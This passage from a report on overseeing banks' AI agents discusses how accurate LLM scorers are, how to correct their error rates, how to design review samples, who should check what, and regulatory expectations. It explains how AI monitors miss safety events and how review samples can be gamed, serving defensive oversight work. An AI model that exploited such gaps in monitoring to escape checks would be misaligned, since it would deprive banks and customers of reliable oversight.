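The most relevant evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026). Three trained people and two OpenAI models used the same definitions to score 242 voice-agent conversations about retail orders and telecoms problems. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the human scores taken only from the first of the three people.

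| Measure | Telecoms: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Reaching the goal after misheard speech | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Customer's experience | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

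The models' scores were close to the annotator's on efficiency, which probably matters least to a bank. The models gave much higher scores than the annotator for the customer's experience and for whether the agent recovered from misheard speech. The gap was widest on irreversible actions in telecoms, where all three annotators gave scores of at least 0.79.

Singh and colleagues interpret that gap as the models missing safety events, but part of their explanation describes the opposite error, false alarms. When an agent correctly handed a risky case to a person, the models sometimes gave it credit and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the job. A bank should therefore state in its scoring instructions that passing a vulnerable customer to an employee counts as a success.

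Across ten measures, the correlation between the person's scores and the models' was above 0.9 in retail, but in telecoms it was only 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5. Both models are now well behind the best available. All the researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells customer service software. None of the conversations were about banking, so a bank can't use this study to estimate its own scorer's accuracy. The study is still good evidence that a scorer can be reliable on one question and poor on another.

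AI graders have done better in studies of other kinds of text. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items, each labelled by three people. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.801, and GPT-4.1, the same model that differed so much from people on telecoms safety, reached 0.792.

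Simple agreement rates can mislead even more. *Testing the Testers* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But if 2% of a bank's conversations contain an error, a scorer that passes every conversation will miss every error and still agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time.

Human labels aren't fully reliable either. Singh and colleagues had three annotators count the turns an agent needed to recover from a mistake, and their averages for one set of telecoms conversations were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. In *HAS-Bench*, two people label each item independently and a third settles disagreements. This is a sensible precaution for the sample a bank uses to test its scorer. Some of the sample should include the audio, because speech recognition often garbled names, phone numbers and email addresses, and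 a transcript alone can't be checked against what the customer said.

### Correcting the scorer's error rate

Suppose the invented bank's chat agent has 10,000 conversations a day and makes a serious error in 2% of them. An AI scorer flags 90% of the conversations with an error, but also 5% of those without one. It flags 180 of the 200 bad conversations and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, or 670 in total. A manager who counted every flag as an error would estimate the error rate at 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

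| True error rate | Bad conversations flagged | Good conversations flagged | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 6.7% |
| 4% | 360 | 480 | 8.4% |

The scorer also makes changes in the true rate hard to detect. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the apparent rate rises by less than one percentage point. A new version of the agent that writes longer replies could cause a similar rise through false alarms alone.

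To correct the figure, people label a random sample without seeing the scorer's verdicts. On average, a sample of 1,000 would look like this:

| | People find an error | People find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags it | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Scorer passes it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In the sample, the scorer flags 6.7% of conversations and people find errors in 2.0%, so the scorer overstates the rate by 4.7 percentage points. The bank subtracts this from the scorer's rate for all conversations:

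corrected rate = 6.7% − 4.7% = 2.0%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this correction is right on average, whatever the sample size. Another method, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses the scorer's sensitivity (the share of bad conversations it flags, here 90%) and specificity (the share of good ones it passes, here 95%). The corrected rate is

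(apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2.0% again. This method is fragile when errors are rare. If the bank believed that the specificity was 96% instead of 95%, it would get 3.1%, and at 94% it would get 0.8%.

Subtraction has a weakness too, because it can give a less precise estimate than the people's labels alone. This follows from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. With 1,000 labelled conversations, the subtracted estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points. If the bank ignored the scorer and used only the people's labels, which found errors in 20 of the 1,000 conversations, the margin would be about ±0.9 points. Subtraction is less precise here because the scorer disagrees with people on 51 conversations in the sample, while only 20 contain an error.

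The scorer is more useful for deciding which conversations people read. With the same 1,000 reviews a day, reviewers could read all 670 flagged conversations and 330 random ones from the 9,330 that passed. They would find about 180 errors a day instead of 20. After 20 days, they would also have found about 14 errors in the 6,600 passed conversations they had read, so the bank could estimate that the scorer misses about 20 errors a day. If the rates stayed steady and reviewers noticed every error, the margin of error on the overall error rate would be about 0.1 percentage points, half that of a purely random sample of the same size.

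Reviewers should see flagged and passed conversations in one mixed queue with the scorer's verdicts hidden, because automation bias may lead them to agree with verdicts they can see. They also need enough time. At six minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 100 hours. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, but they also had to score 12 measures and compare each conversation with a model answer. At Reassured's volume, a scorer that flagged 6.7% of calls would send reviewers 134,000 calls a month, so a large firm may have to sample the flagged calls as well as the passed ones.

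### After a reviewer finds a bad conversation

When a reviewer finds the false answer about early closure, the bank should first contact the customer. If the account is still open, a quick correction can prevent the loss. If the customer has already closed it because of the answer, the bank should refund the 90 days' interest. The Financial Conduct Authority's examples of good practice include a firm whose quality assurance staff reopen the case, correct the outcome and update the customer. That firm then coaches the employee, but a bank using an AI agent has to change the agent's instructions or the documents it relies on.

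The bank then needs to find everyone else who received the same answer. Searching for the exact sentence won't be enough, because the agent words its replies differently each time. The bank can give the scorer a new question, such as whether the agent described the closure charge correctly, and run it on every stored conversation about savings accounts. It can also list customers who paid the charge and read any chats they had in the weeks before. This second search may find conversations that were scored incorrectly, and it identifies the people who have already lost money.

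In the meantime, the bank can send questions about early closure to employees instead of letting the agent answer them. If these make up 2% of conversations, staff will have 200 more a day to handle. The bank could instead have the agent insert approved text about the charge. The bank should pause the agent entirely if it can't tell which subjects are affected, or if the mistake could do serious harm, such as when the agent keeps failing to notice that customers have mentioned suicide.

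Before the agent answers such questions again, the bank should replay each original question several times. It also needs to check live conversations after the change. The Financial Conduct Authority describes a firm that found its live chat unclear and responded with measures including staff training and better handling of escalated cases. Later evidence showed that the firm was still passing customers from one employee to another. If the bank keeps the new question in its scorer, it should also rescore earlier months. Otherwise, the extra question alone could make the agent appear to have got worse.

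## Who in the bank should do each check, and what do supervisors expect?

A check can fail because the wrong person does it. A manager whose bonus depends on settling disputes quickly has a reason to approve decisions without scrutiny, and to prefer a sample that makes the agent look accurate. Banks have a standard way of separating the people who run an operation from those who check it, and it works for AI agents too. Supervisors have also begun to set out what they expect, though most of their guidance is not legally binding.

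### The three lines of defence

Banks divide the control of risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The business units that serve customers are the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk management and compliance, the second line, set limits and test whether the business keeps to them. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both and reports to the board. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, described this division in its 2015 principles on corporate governance.

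For the dispute agent, the business unit is the disputes department. Its staff should approve actions, decide escalated cases and do the first quality checks, because they know the work and the department is responsible for the result. The people who built the agent shouldn't approve its decisions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) described a similar separation in its June 2026 draft guidance, with staff who took no part in designing an AI system monitoring it after launch.

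| Check | Who does it | How risk and compliance test it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | Dispute staff | Plant known errors in the queue |
| Deciding escalated cases | Experienced dispute staff | Read cases just below the triggers, and random unflagged ones |
| Signing off a batch | A disputes supervisor | Compare the totals with an independent source |
| Checking finished cases | The department's quality staff | Draw the sample and reread part of it |
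| Answering customers' challenges | Dispute staff who didn't handle the original case | Read refusals that nobody challenged |
| Reviewing conversations | The department's quality staff | Compare the AI scorer's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen them |

Internal audit examines the whole arrangement. Auditors could pick 30 credits from the ledger and check whether the right trigger fired for each one, who approved the credit and what that person had read. They could also check whether the error rate in the board's papers matches the reviewers' own records, and whether anyone acted on the last set of findings. Auditors shouldn't choose the triggers, because they would later have to judge their own choice.

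One named person should also answer for the agent as a whole. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's draft, separates this accountability from oversight, the everyday work of monitoring and stepping in. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes further in its own *Response to Consultation*. It wants the owner of any high-risk system to be senior, and to remain answerable when a vendor built the system or nobody can explain its decision. This seems right for systematic errors, because a clerk who approves 80 disputes a day can answer for a careless approval, but not for a fault that an update introduced into every hotel claim.

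Banks disagree with the FSB about how strict the separation should be. The FSB's draft called it "essential" to keep audit, risk management and testing separate from development teams, according to the Institute of International Finance's *Response to Consultation*. The institute, a global association of financial firms, replied that this isn't essential for every use. Some firms put business and technology staff in one team for low-risk uses, but keep validation and audit independent. GFMA (2026), which represents banks and other capital markets firms, suggested letting business units test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line. That is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but would be a poor choice for an agent that moves customers' money, even in small amounts.

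Independent testing is also harder because most banks buy their language models from outside companies. In the Institute of International Finance's 2026 survey, more than half of the firms said they couldn't validate a bought model as thoroughly as one of their own. Many couldn't see its training data or find out how the supplier had updated it. Risk and compliance therefore have to judge the agent mainly by its results, for example by running it on old disputes after every change.

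### When the agent's team picks the sample

Suppose the disputes department chooses the 40 finished cases that reviewers read each day, and it picks only credits, perhaps because refusals take longer to read. As before, the agent makes 20 errors a day, 10 among 200 refusals and 10 among 1,800 credits. The error rate estimated from the sample would then be about 0.6% instead of 1%, even after a correction for errors that reviewers miss. A fault in the refusals could continue indefinitely without appearing in the sample, even though nobody had recorded a false figure.

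Advance notice can distort the result with even less effort. A daily random sample of 40 files contains about two wrong decisions every five days. If the department knew which files reviewers would read and corrected one of those two decisions, it would halve its measured error rate. The agent would still make 20 errors a day, and almost all of them would go uncorrected.

The list of cases can also be incomplete. Suppose 40 disputes drop off the list each day because staff reopen them after customers reply to the refusal. If those 40 contain 8 of the day's errors, the remaining cases have an error rate of 0.6%, and even a random sample of them will tend to understate the day's overall error rate.

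Risk and compliance can prevent all three problems without reading every file themselves. They match the list of cases against the ledger and the complaints log, draw the sample at random after the cases have closed, and save a copy of each file before telling the department which ones they chose. The department's quality staff can then read all 40, while an independent tester rereads 10 of them without seeing the first verdict. At six minutes a file, the rereading takes an hour a day.

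The same applies to planted errors. In the earlier example of two kinds of error, reviewers caught 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of those visible only in the source records. A department that planted errors in its own queue could plant only the obvious kind and report a catch rate of 95%, when the average across both kinds was 70%.

### When compliance tests its own approvals

Compliance staff who approve an agent's daily cases are doing the business's work, so someone else has to test that work. This is true even if the bank was worried about its new agent and asked them to approve every decision because they are independent and know the rules.

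With the same two kinds of error, approvers stop 14 of the 20 daily errors and miss 6, nearly all of them the hard kind. If compliance later tests approved cases with the same skills and records, it will notice only about half of the errors in the cases it tests. If it assumes it notices 70%, it will estimate that about 4 errors a day get through, when the actual number is 6. Staff who reread their own cases would probably do worse, and every mistake they found would count against them.

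Workload is another problem. Approving 2,000 cases a day takes 25 people. Customers are waiting for those approvals, while tests can usually be delayed, so compliance would probably postpone the tests in a busy week. Having too few staff can limit what a bank finds out. U.S. Bank, for example, stopped testing transactions below its alert limits when it didn't have enough investigators.

Compliance specialists should make some decisions, such as whether to report suspicious activity. A separate testing team or internal audit should then review those decisions. A small bank without enough people for this could use staff from another department or hire an outside firm.

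Independent review would also help when the business finds a fault and wants to dismiss it, as Wells Fargo's staff did in 2013. Risk or compliance, not the business, should recalculate the past decisions before anyone closes the case as harmless.

### Which rules are binding

Of the five documents most relevant to human review of bank agents, only the EU's AI Act is law.

| Document | Status | Binding on banks? |
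|---|---|---|
| FSB's sound practices for AI | Final since 15 October 2026 | No |
| Guidelines on AI risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Proposed in November 2025; MAS was still preparing them in August 2026 | Not legally, but MAS can weigh a bank's compliance when it assesses the bank |
| Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026 | No |
| US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 | Issued on 17 April 2026 | No, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI |
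| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to credit assessment systems from 2 December 2027 | Yes |

Banks must meet payment deadlines, investigate disputes and avoid deceptive statements whether a person or an AI agent does the work, even though there are no binding rules specifically on AI agents.

### From the FSB's June draft to its October guidance

The FSB's guidance has 12 practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from design to daily use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The tenth is human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy.

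In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board listed six common forms of oversight. They correspond fairly closely to the arrangements compared here.

| FSB's term | What it means | Example for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Approval before execution |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | Exception-only escalation |
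| AI-in-the-loop | Software helps people to monitor the system | An alert when refusals suddenly rise |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much freedom the system has | A $500 limit on credits |
| Kill switch | People can stop or restrict the system | Pausing all hotel claims |
| Contestability | Customers can appeal | A request for a person to review a refusal |

Sampling after execution isn't on the list, although the draft separately mentioned periodic spot-checks of generative AI. For agents that make payments, the draft suggested requiring a person's approval, or dual authorisation, above a certain value. It also suggested keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction. Given Citi's mistaken payments, a bank would be unwise to rely on dual authorisation without also setting a fixed limit.

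A kill switch is only useful if the bank can manage without the agent. Suppose the dispute agent's bank relies on escalation and employs three reviewers. If it pauses the agent, the reviewers can handle only 240 of the 2,000 disputes that arrive each day, at six minutes each. After ten business days, 17,600 would be waiting, and in practice more, because reviewers would need longer per case without the agent. The Institute of International Finance made a similar objection to another part of the draft, which suggested continuing an AI-enabled service manually if a supplier failed. It pointed out that firms that automate work on a large scale don't keep the staff in reserve. That is a good reason to build switches that stop one type of claim instead of the whole agent.

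The FSB received about 120 responses to the draft, mostly from financial firms, their associations and companies that sell technology or advice (Financial Stability Board, 2026). It then strengthened the advice on agents and made approval triggers a central part of it. The final guidance says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The draft had mentioned approval for high-risk actions, but only in a long list of steps that some firms take.

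Risk-based triggers, like the factors in Singapore's SAFR design, can miss wrong decisions on ordinary $150 claims, so a bank that follows the FSB's advice still needs to review random samples to find them.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase that GFMA and JPMorgan Chase had objected to. According to Reuters, the FSB instead wants firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. BNY's "digital employees" have their own logins, which helps trace who did what, but supervising them like staff is dangerous. If a clerk has handled 500 disputes well, a manager can reasonably trust them with a slightly unusual one, but an agent with the same record may fail on it in a way that no clerk would.

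### How to detect rubber-stamping

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board advised firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged (rubber-stamping). It also advised them to look into frequent overrides, which may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Both suggestions are sensible, but the first is hard to apply when an agent is usually right.

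A dispute reviewer who catches 70% of errors rejects 0.7% of cases. The chance that such a reviewer rejects nothing in n cases is 0.993^n, which falls to 5% after 427 cases, or just over five days' work. A manager could investigate anyone who goes that long without a rejection. But in a team of 25 conscientious reviewers, about one would be under suspicion at any time by chance. A reviewer who never reads the files could also avoid suspicion by rejecting a case at random every day or two.

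Planted errors can identify a careless reviewer much sooner. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would miss three in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so missing three planted errors is stronger evidence of carelessness than 427 ordinary cases. Rejecting cases at random also wouldn't help a careless reviewer much.

The draft also suggested preventing automation bias with performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. There is little evidence that this works, and the bonuses that Beck and colleagues tested made no consistent difference.

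### Singapore, the United States and the European Union

Under the guidelines MAS proposed in November 2025, banks would keep an inventory of their AI systems and judge each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the bank relies on it. An agent that acts without approval would score higher on reliance and so need stronger controls. MAS also proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final version.

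The agentic AI framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covers all industries. It recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is high-stakes or irreversible. It also advises organisations to train approvers and audit whether their oversight works, because approvers may come to trust the agent too much.

In the US, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers how banks develop, test and use models, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers' *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to the FSB. The agencies planned to seek public comment on how banks use such AI.

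As a result, the statistical score used to flag disputes may fall under the guidance while the agent that decides them does not. Better Markets sees a widening gap between what banks deploy and what supervisors cover. The banks' groups had complained that the 2011 guidance relied on validation methods poorly suited to generative AI. Both have a point. A test that assumes the same input always gives the same output isn't much use for an agent, but the "effective challenge" expected under the 2011 guidance, meaning criticism from informed people with no stake in the model, suits an agent well. Banks can keep applying it voluntarily.

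Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

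The Act makes oversight depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context, and doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 through escalation if its staff could intervene in practice. These rules and the right to an explanation in Article 86 probably won't cover the dispute agent. Systems for detecting financial fraud are also outside the credit category.

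### The argument over approval

The FSB's draft does not treat having a person in every decision as always a good safeguard. It distinguishes "tick-the-box" oversight from effective oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to step in. It recommends human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim, and presents human-in-command as the form of oversight aimed at highly autonomous agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as a response to the limits of human review on a large scale. Low catch rates in experiments and the cost of approving thousands of small decisions support the FSB's doubts.

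Better Markets wants "a strong presumption against full autonomy" for agents that handle customers' funds or make decisions with legal consequences for consumers. A bank would have to document a compelling reason to let such an agent act alone. The group argues that agents can do harm faster than people can notice or repair it, and that if the FSB's practices are voluntary, firms in a hurry will pick the ones they already follow. It asks national authorities to turn the practices into enforceable expectations, and the FSB to revisit them at least every 18 to 24 months.

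Speed is a strong argument against relying on later checks alone, because an agent can make hundreds of payments before anyone reads the first file. But a fixed limit in the payment system also stops a fast-moving agent, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer who may tire. Approval is also a weak remedy for some of the harm Better Markets describes. Better Markets cites a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle a case in Massachusetts, after its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Independent staff comparing refusal rates between groups would have been more likely to notice the problem than someone approving one application at a time.

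Industry groups want firms to have more freedom to choose how they oversee AI. The Institute of International Finance asked the FSB to replace the term "human oversight" with "human accountability and effective oversight", because the original term might push firms into low-value checks. GFMA wants supervisors to ask whether oversight works in practice, not whether a review step formally exists. JPMorgan Chase accepts that human approval is important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but says that such approval has practical limits and that sampling or later review can be enough for other actions.

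Industry groups make a weaker case when they suggest that AI can take over much of the checking. In the Institute of International Finance's survey, 81% of firms used AI to automate or support the governance of their AI models in the first half of 2026, which shows that the practice is common but not that it works. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers write that agents overseeing other agents have been more accurate than people in certain contexts, but they give no figures. Their claim is more plausible for plainly dangerous actions than for subtle errors that several models share.

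The two camps are closer than their language suggests, since both accept approval for large or irreversible actions and want a named person to answer for the agent. They differ mainly over what a bank must prove before it lets an agent act alone. Under Better Markets' presumption, the bank using the dispute agent would need evidence, such as an error rate from an independently drawn sample, before it let the agent refuse claims without approval. Under the flexible approach, the bank could start with its own assessment of the risk, and the evidence might come only after the agent had refused thousands of customers.
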